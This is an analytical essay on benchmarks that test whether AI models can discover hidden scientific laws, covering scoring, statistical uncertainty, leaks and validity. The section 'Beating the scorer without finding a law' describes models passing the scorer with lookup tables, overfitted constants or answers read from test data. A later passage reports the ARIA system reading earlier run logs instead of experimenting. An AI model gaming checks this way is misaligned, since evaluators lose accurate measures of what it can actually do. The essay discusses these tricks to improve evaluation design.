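The published figures for one to five attempts are enough to work out how often each model succeeded. A world with exactly one success counts as 1 in pass@5 but 0.8 in pass@4, while a world with more successes counts as 1 in both. Opus 4.7's score drops from 50.0% at pass@5 to 47.2% at pass@4, so three worlds had exactly one success. The same reasoning gives the other counts.

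| Successes in five attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds, Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Worlds, GPT-5.5 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Opus 4.7's 50% therefore includes six worlds in which most of its attempts failed. A grader can pick out the one or two good submissions by comparing them with the true law, but a scientist who runs the model five times on a real problem has five proposed laws, most of them wrong, and no true law to check them against. If the scientist accepted a law only when most attempts found it, no model would solve more than five of the 22 worlds (23%), and Opus 4.7's lead would disappear.

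The scientist could run new experiments to choose among the five laws, and would probably eliminate some that predict badly. But five attempts already use up to 80 rounds of experiments instead of 16, and a law can predict well even if its explanation is wrong. Letting the model choose is also unreliable. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini select among its own formulas, it achieved only a small part of the available gain.

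A builder who wants to report several attempts should have the model choose one submission without feedback and score only that one. Pass@5 can still show whether a model can ever find the answer. Wiemann and colleagues take the gap between pass@1 and pass@5 as a sign that further training could raise scores on DiscoverPhysics, though they caution that the training might not improve scientific discovery in general.

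Wiemann and colleagues report a pass@1 of 26.4% ± 0.3 for Opus 4.7. The 0.3 comes from repeating the random selection of attempts 1,000 times, so more repetitions would shrink it toward zero without any new data. The variation in success rate between worlds in the table above gives a standard error of about 7 points, so Opus 4.7's lead of about 5 points over GPT-5.5 could easily depend on which worlds the benchmark happens to contain.

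Comparing two models task by task gives a better estimate of the difference between them. Huang and colleagues did this by repeatedly resampling their 118 problems, keeping the two models' scores on each problem paired. GPT-6 beat GPT-5.5 by 14.2 points on recovering hidden structure, with a 95% interval of 8.9 to 19.7. It led by 1.2 points on fit to real data, but the interval ran from −1.5 to 4.0, so the two models may be equally good on that measure.

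### Beating the scorer without finding a law

Most of these benchmarks take code as the submission, and code can predict well without containing a law. In the gravitation task, for example, a model could store its 200 measurements in a table and estimate the force at any new point from the nearest entries. A formula with too many fitted constants can also reproduce the measurements without expressing the law. A one-variable polynomial with eight coefficients can pass exactly through eight measurements, whatever law produced them.

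This can happen without any intent to cheat. In the tests reported in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, the symbolic regression program PySR predicted accurately on 74.5% of NewtonBench tasks but found the right formula on only 24.1%. In one task it added a sine term that the hidden law doesn't contain.

SciLaws-Bench checks for submissions of this kind. For every task with real data, GPT-5.4-mini reads the submitted code and looks for lookup tables, long lists of numbers, values copied from the data, and more fitted constants than the task allows. The share of tasks that failed this check ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash to 9.3% (11 of 118) for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-6 failed on 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.5%, and Kimi K3 on 6.8%.

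A failed check sets the validity score to zero but leaves the fit score unchanged, so a lookup table can still get a high fit score. The percentages are also too uncertain to rank the models precisely. Across all validity requirements, the judge disagreed with the experts' majority verdict on 8% of items. If its error rate on this check were similar, judge errors could explain most of the differences between models.

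A program can do part of this check more consistently by counting the numeric constants in the submitted code. DiscoverPhysics limits only the constants that a fitting tool adjusts, which is not enough because a model can write other numbers directly into its function.

A model might also write code that reads the answer from the test data or the simulator. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues block access to files and the network in the environment where the code runs.

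### Private worlds and leaks

Once a benchmark is public, its hidden laws can end up in training data. The NewtonBench paper lists all 108 altered laws, and the code has been public since 2025. A model trained on either could recall that gravity in NewtonBench falls off as r^1.5, so altering the law would no longer prevent the model from answering from memory.

DiscoverPhysics keeps 11 worlds private to guard against leaks, and Wiemann and colleagues also leave the names of those worlds out of their figures. If a later model does much better on the public half than on the private half, and earlier models did not, a leak is a likely reason. But 11 worlds are too few to reveal a small leak. If success varies between worlds as much as it did for Opus 4.7, a gap of up to about 28 points between the halves could be due to chance.

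Private worlds make results harder to check, because readers can't examine the laws or the grading rubrics. Wiemann and colleagues offer the full set to researchers on request, which helps, but each extra copy makes a leak more likely. Yu and colleagues used only the public half, so they can't compare scores on public and private worlds.

The alternative is to keep making new laws, which Zhao and colleagues can do by rerunning SciGame's pipeline. NewtonBench could apply new mutations to the same textbook laws and keep the mutated laws private, though people would have to check each one by hand. In either case, testing a model on the old and new tasks without letting it take measurements would help show whether it remembers the old ones.

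### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

The table gives the highest published overall scores for each set-up. The November 2026 results are from Yu and colleagues, and the others are from the benchmarks' own builders.

| Benchmark | What is hidden | What counts as success | Best model and score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench | An altered textbook law | Formula matches, ignoring constants | GPT-5: 75.9% | Dec 2025 |
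| NewtonBench, newer runs | The same laws | The same, with another judge | Muse-Glimmer-30B with EpiCompass: 72.1% | Nov 2026 |
| DiscoverPhysics, all 22 worlds | Laws of motion, sometimes with invisible matter | Accurate prediction and good explanation | Claude Opus 4.7: 26.4% in one attempt | May 2026 |
| DiscoverPhysics, 11 public worlds | The same kind of laws | The same, with another judge | Gemini 3.7 Flash with EpiCompass: 15.2% in one attempt | Nov 2026 |
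| ActiveSciBench-Chem, 57 tasks | An enzyme rate law and its relevant inputs | Formula matches, ignoring constants | GPT-4o-mini in a purpose-built system: 35.1% | May 2026 |
| ActiveSciBench-Chem, 81 tasks | An enzyme rate law from listed families | Small prediction error | Gemini 3.7 Flash with EpiCompass: 90.1% | Nov 2026 |
| SciLaws-Parallel | A published formula with new terms | Complete structure recovered | GPT-6: 42% | Sep 2026 |
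| SciGame, altered recent relations | An altered version of a new finding | Exact formula | GPT-6 Astra: 16.7% | Oct 2026 |
| LongChang | One altered law in a room, with no hint that it exists | Correct law, with evidence for every claim | GPT-6 Astra: 16.7% | Oct 2026 |

Scores on NewtonBench's easy laws are close to the ceiling. With EpiCompass, Muse-Glimmer-30B solved 94.4% of them as bare equations and 97.2% in simple systems. On hard laws in complex systems, it solved 16.7%, well below GPT-5's 40.3%. The newer runs all used small or mid-size models, and Mandve and Fernando's October 2026 study used GPT-4.1 models from 2025. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the best models of late 2026 could probably score well above 40.3%, but the published scores don't show how close they are to the ceiling.

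The two ActiveSciBench-Chem results, 35.1% and 90.1% six months later, can't be compared directly because nearly everything about the test changed. The later scoring required only accurate predictions instead of the right formula. By a prediction-based measure, the earlier system scored 50.9%. Yu and colleagues, who reported the later result, also used a different set of tasks, told the models which families of reaction mechanism were possible, and allowed up to 60 experiments. The earlier paper's budget comparison used 20 for its own system. The models differed too. Gemini 3.7 Flash is much newer than GPT-4o-mini and scored 87.7% even with the plain loop. It also received an extra explanation of the temperature and acidity effects that the other two models in its study did not get.

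Even a percentage that doesn't depend on a success threshold can mislead. On the real-data half of SciLaws-Bench, a fit score of 50% means matching the best published formula, so GPT-6's average of 51.3% does not mean half marks.

Three of these results are 16.7%, but each measures something different. Muse-Glimmer-30B found the right form of NewtonBench's hardest laws in 12 of 72 runs, and a run counted even if the constants were wrong. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in 12 of 72 runs on SciGame's altered recent relations, but it had to write the exact formula, not just predict accurately. In LongChang, Yang and colleagues counted 7 discoveries in GPT-6 Astra's 42 runs, and the model had to notice for itself that a law had changed.

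## What a score says about AI-driven science

A law-discovery score doesn't show whether AI can do science, though people cite such scores as evidence on both sides. GPT-6 fully recovered 42% of the hidden laws in SciLaws-Parallel. That result is not enough to conclude that AI now discovers scientific laws, or that it fails to do so more often than it succeeds.

### From a score to a claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy on a particular textbook's problems. A construct is an abstract ability, such as mathematical reasoning. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably solve textbook problems in linear algebra. Showing that the model reasons like a human expert takes much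 more evidence, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, which the Olympiad hardly tests.

"GPT-6 would recover about 42% of new laws made in the same way" is a claim about a criterion, and it needs only a fair sample of tasks and enough runs. "GPT-6 can make scientific discoveries" is a claim about a construct. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The model recovers hidden laws in a simulator.
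2. The simulated tasks resemble problems that scientists face.
3. A model that does well on the simulated tasks also does well on the real problems.
4. The parts of research that the benchmark leaves out don't hold the model back.
5. So the model can make scientific discoveries.

The score is evidence for the first statement only. The pessimist's argument also has gaps. For a low score to show that AI can't make discoveries, discovery must depend on the tested skill, and the model must be unable to compensate with the help available in real research, such as colleagues, better software or repeated attempts. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives three questions for checking such arguments: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

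Construct validity is how well a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and many benchmark papers don't discuss it. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared models with people.

Papers introducing law-discovery benchmarks differ in how much they claim. Zheng and colleagues hope that NewtonBench will guide AI development by "faithfully measuring genuine scientific intelligence", which is a claim about an underlying ability. Their ethics statement more cautiously describes the tasks as "not directly suitable for training LLMs to discover real-world physics". Wiemann and colleagues call DiscoverPhysics the strongest test they know of for iterative research, but caution that skills gained by training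 on it might not "generalize to scientific discovery more broadly". Huang and colleagues describe SciLaws-Bench as "covering only part of the broader discovery process".

The two statements about NewtonBench are compatible. Training on its altered laws could teach a model false physics, while testing on them could still show how well the model experiments. But the test results apply to real physics only if that skill carries over, which NewtonBench cannot test because it contains no real physics.

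### Whether the tasks resemble real problems

A test has content validity if it covers the whole of an ability rather than "only an easily measurable subset" (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). NewtonBench's main results all come from exact readings, which make measurement easy but which no real instrument provides.

Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini with four levels of random noise. The lowest level, 0.0001, cut symbolic accuracy by 13% to 15%, and accuracy kept falling as the noise rose to 0.1. Prediction error stayed fairly stable, even though fewer of the model's formulas were correct. Noise makes it harder to tell rival formulas apart, so a score from exact data probably overstates how often the same model would identify the right equation in a laboratory.

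DiscoverPhysics adds noise to its readings, but Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that it has no systematic instrument errors, which are harder to deal with. If each reading has a random error of 5%, the average of 100 readings has an error of about 0.5%. But if the instrument always reads 5% too high, the average will also be 5% too high. To find that error, a scientist has to suspect the instrument and check it against another one.

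SciLaws-Real comes closer to scientific practice because it uses data from published research. GPT-6 fitted the test data better than the best published formula on 59% of the 46 problems whose formula no model had recalled, and on 36% of the 11 problems whose formula every model had recalled. The averages for all fourteen models were 36% and 12%. This is the best evidence from any of these benchmarks that a model can produce something a scientist might use. But researchers may have chosen some of the published formulas for their simplicity or physical meaning rather than their fit. A better fit also doesn't make a formula valid, as the gold task showed.

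Even in SciLaws-Real, people had chosen the question, found the data and cleaned it before the model started. That is normal for a benchmark. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks.

### Whether the skill transfers

The most direct test would compare models' scores with their contributions to real research. The papers that introduced NewtonBench, DiscoverPhysics and SciLaws-Bench don't include such a comparison, and Wiemann and colleagues say assessing transfer would require further work.

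A study of this kind would be expensive. Researchers could give ten models the same open questions in chemistry, have laboratories test the proposals without knowing which model made them, and compare the number of confirmed findings with each model's benchmark score. Ten models would probably be too few. If the correlation were 0.6, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the result would be consistent with no correlation at all.

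Comparing benchmarks with each other takes less work. If several of them measure the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning or knowledge, often agreed no more closely than benchmarks for different abilities. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same ability.

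Desai and colleagues included only single-turn tasks, so their results don't cover law discovery directly. But a law-discovery score could also reflect general ability, or skill at using tools over many turns, more than skill at experimenting.

The correlation of 0.83 that Huang and colleagues found between fit to real data and recovery of hidden laws doesn't settle this. A latent factor model, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as the simplest way to express these ideas in mathematics, shows why. Suppose that two scores both depend on general ability g:

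x₁ = a·g + e₁
x₂ = b·g + e₂

All the scores are standardized, and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to g and to each other. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is then a·b. If each score correlates at 0.91 with general ability, the two scores correlate at 0.83 with each other, even though they share no specifically scientific skill. To rule out general ability as the explanation, researchers could run the same fourteen models on mathematics and coding tests and check whether the two scores still correlate after removing the part of each score that those tests predict.

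Law-discovery benchmarks don't always rank models in the same order. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on SciLaws-Parallel, with an average structure score of 58.3% against 48.1%. On SciGame's altered recent relations, where models chose their own measurements, Sol predicted accurately in 73.6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 68.1%. That lead is only 4 runs out of 72, and the two benchmarks score different things, so this is weak evidence that they conflict. A proper check would need a dozen or more models, all tested on several of these benchmarks.

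Transfer to real research may also weaken over time. If a company trains its models on tasks like NewtonBench's, their scores can rise without the models getting better at real research, which Salaudeen and colleagues compare to teaching to the test. One warning sign would be a large gain on one law-discovery benchmark with no gain on the others.

### What the format leaves out

The table lists parts of research that a typical law-discovery benchmark does for the model. For each part, it gives the closest thing to an exception among the benchmarks covered so far.

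| Part of research | What the benchmark does instead | Closest exception |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The prompt asks for the law of a particular system | LongChang lets the model explore a room without a set task |
| Inventing concepts | The interface names the quantities to relate | UltraDiscovery hides an unfamiliar kind of identity |
| Building instruments | The oracle returns finished readings | LongChang lets the model build simple equipment |
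| Deciding whether an anomaly is real | The simulator has no faulty equipment | LongChang has a control scene with ordinary physics |
| Working without a guarantee that a short law exists | The builder wrote a short law | SciLaws-Real uses data with no known true equation |
| Persuading other scientists | The scorer already has the answer | BoxingGym tests whether an explanation helps another model |

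A benchmark that supplies the concepts leaves out decisions like the one astronomers faced over Mercury's orbit. In the nineteenth century, they found that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). They had to decide whether the observations were wrong, an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury, or Newton's law was wrong.

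In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in the law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. If gravity falls off as 1/r^(2+δ), the closest point of an orbit advances by about πδ radians per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits per century, so an advance of 43 arcseconds per century is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, which gives δ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

Hall's law is the kind of answer NewtonBench tests for, since the benchmark's altered law of gravitation also differs from Newton's only in the exponent. Hall's law predicted Mercury's orbit correctly but was wrong. The same exponent would advance the Moon's closest point by about 140 arcseconds per century, and studies of the Moon's motion had ruled that out by 1903. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's 43 arcseconds in 1915 by replacing the force of gravity with curved spacetime. A model that can only adjust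 the terms of an equation would not have found that explanation.

Persuasion is harder to simulate, because scientists can accept the same result and still disagree about what it means. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of it in 1887 and found none. Many physicists, including Michelson, continued to believe in the ether and assumed that something was hiding its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by just enough to cancel the expected signal.

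Lorentz's proposal predicts the result of the experiment, so it would pass a test of prediction error. Einstein's special theory of relativity predicts the same result without an ether, so physicists had to choose between the two on other grounds, including simplicity and how much else each theory explained. DiscoverPhysics could grade such a choice with its rubric, but only because the people who wrote the rubric already know the right answer.

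In most of these benchmarks, the model can safely assume that a short formula exists and keep looking for one. In some fields, though, many relationships have no such formula. Builders could easily test whether models recognize these cases by adding some systems whose outputs come from a long, irregular function and accepting "no simple law fits these data" as the correct answer. Models that submitted a short formula anyway would lose marks.

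### The record of 2026

AI has proved major open theorems this year, which scores on law discovery gave little reason to expect. In November 2026, for example, an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers, on the third day of a run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

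NewtonBench's oracle returns a number, and the model gets no verdict on its law before the episode ends. In mathematics, a proof checker serves as the oracle and gives a verdict on every attempt, for as many attempts as the system's resources allow. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in one attempt, 500 independent attempts give it a better than 99% chance of at least one correct proof, and the checker identifies it. Without a checker, the model would still produce about five correct proofs but couldn't distinguish them from the incorrect ones.

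A low score for single attempts is compatible with spectacular results in mathematics. A benchmark score averages results over all tasks, including the failures, whereas a famous theorem needs only one success. Nobody publishes a full list of the open problems that AI systems tried and failed to solve, so we can't calculate a success rate from the theorems of 2026 to compare with a benchmark score.

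People had usually posed these problems already. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants an artificial general intelligence to invent its own conjectures, "not just prove existing ones" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*). Even so, solving an existing problem can require new ideas. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though he added that it was still combining ideas from the existing literature (Zhang 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily).

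Testing hypotheses in empirical science is slow and expensive. Co-Scientist, a Google system that Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, uses several AI agents to propose and rank hypotheses, but laboratories have to test them. Testing takes even longer in medicine. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

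Nobody can run 500 Phase 3 trials and keep the drug that works, so the quality of the first few proposals matters much more than in mathematics, and single-attempt scores are more relevant. A model that usually submits the wrong law, even with clean data and a simple system, will probably make many wrong proposals in a laboratory, and scientists should plan to check them.

No law-discovery score could have predicted whether rentosertib works, because that depends on how the human body responds to the drug, which none of the benchmarks' simulators models. The search that led to the drug was also for a molecule and the protein it should act on, rather than an equation.

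The trial also shows why the untested parts of research may be the bottleneck. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, and scientists spend two of those years finding the molecule. An AI that found it instantly would shorten the project by only a sixth. In a field where most of the work is analyzing existing data, the same skill could save far more time.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Hassabis proposed a much harder test than any of these benchmarks. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI", he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

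Unlike law-discovery benchmarks, the test would require a system to form new concepts from very little data. Physicists in 1911 knew that Mercury's orbit precessed 43 arcseconds per century more than Newtonian gravity predicted, but Hall had shown that changing the exponent in Newton's law could account for the difference.

Zhang describes two early attempts to build models of this kind. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. In one answer, the model suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, and it often imitated the language of old physics texts without following the physics.

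Hla also gave the model the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. This raises the same objection as BACON's tables, because the person who wrote the prompt had already done part of the inventing. Success after such a hint would show that a model can develop the idea, but not that it can come up with it.

Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Some of the documents had the wrong date, and digitization had introduced other errors. Such a leak would badly damage the 1911 test, since a single misdated textbook could contain Einstein's equations.

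If a model trained only on text from before 1911 failed to derive general relativity, that would be hard to interpret too. Far less text survives from that period than companies use to train a modern model, so the model may be weak at everything. Researchers should first check whether it can solve ordinary physics problems of its time, such as those in a 1905 examination paper. If it can't, its failure to derive general relativity shows nothing about whether AI can invent concepts.

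Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models would fail for a deeper reason. He distinguishes induction, which finds a general rule from many observations, from deduction, which works out what follows from given premises, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. He accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein had too few observations to find those assumptions by induction, and he could not have deduced them because they were his premises. Zahavy concludes that a language model is "structurally incapable" of the leap to such assumptions and suggests that models need a simulated physical world to reason with.

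Zhang's argument shows that general relativity required more than fitting data, but it leaves open whether language models can do more than that. The new abstractions in the Erdős result are a small piece of evidence that they can. Zhang also cites the experiment in which a neural network predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. That network was trained only on the positions of simulated planets, so the experiment is poor evidence about a language model trained on physics books.

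The 1911 test would also measure progress poorly. It has only one task, so it could not distinguish between systems that fail, and researchers would have to train a new model for each attempt. A set of twenty historical discoveries of varying difficulty, each with its own cutoff date, would give more information but need even more training.

### Why builders use simulators anyway

Simulators avoid most of these problems. The builder knows the right answer, so a scorer can check a submission in seconds. A scientist who proposes a law of nature may wait years to learn whether it is right, as Hall did with his exponent.

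These benchmarks are also cheap to run. Zheng and colleagues estimate that all their experiments cost about $10,000. They ran eleven models four times on each of 324 tasks, both with and without a code tool, for a total of 28,512 runs at about 35 cents each.

Benchmark builders can also repeat a discovery under different conditions, which is impossible in real science. Nobody can rerun Einstein's work from 1907 without the elevator thought experiment to see whether he still finds general relativity. In NewtonBench, Zheng and colleagues can keep the law the same and change only the system around it, so they know that this change caused any drop in score.

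ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) makes a similar case for simulated worlds. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, wanted to know how useful AI-run laboratories might be. It built Albert, a system in which language-model agents share the work of proposing hypotheses and running experiments, and placed it in five simulated worlds with about five unfamiliar rules each. ARIA argues that such worlds can "separate recall from experimental search", but notes that they don't test "end-to-end real-world discovery".

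The results varied by model and by world. Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. An agency choosing a model for a chemistry laboratory would learn more from these separate results than from an overall score.

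ARIA also found a problem it could fix before connecting such a system to real equipment. When Albert could see the logs of earlier runs, it sometimes read them instead of doing its own experiments. That would be sensible in a laboratory, but it meant the runs were no longer independent, so ARIA blocked access to the logs.

The way ARIA counts successes limits what its scores can show. It reports the best of three runs and doesn't penalize incorrect rules, so a system could propose twenty rules, get five right and receive full marks. A laboratory would have to pay to test the other fifteen. An agency using the score to decide whether to fund an AI-run laboratory would also need to know how many of the proposed rules were false.
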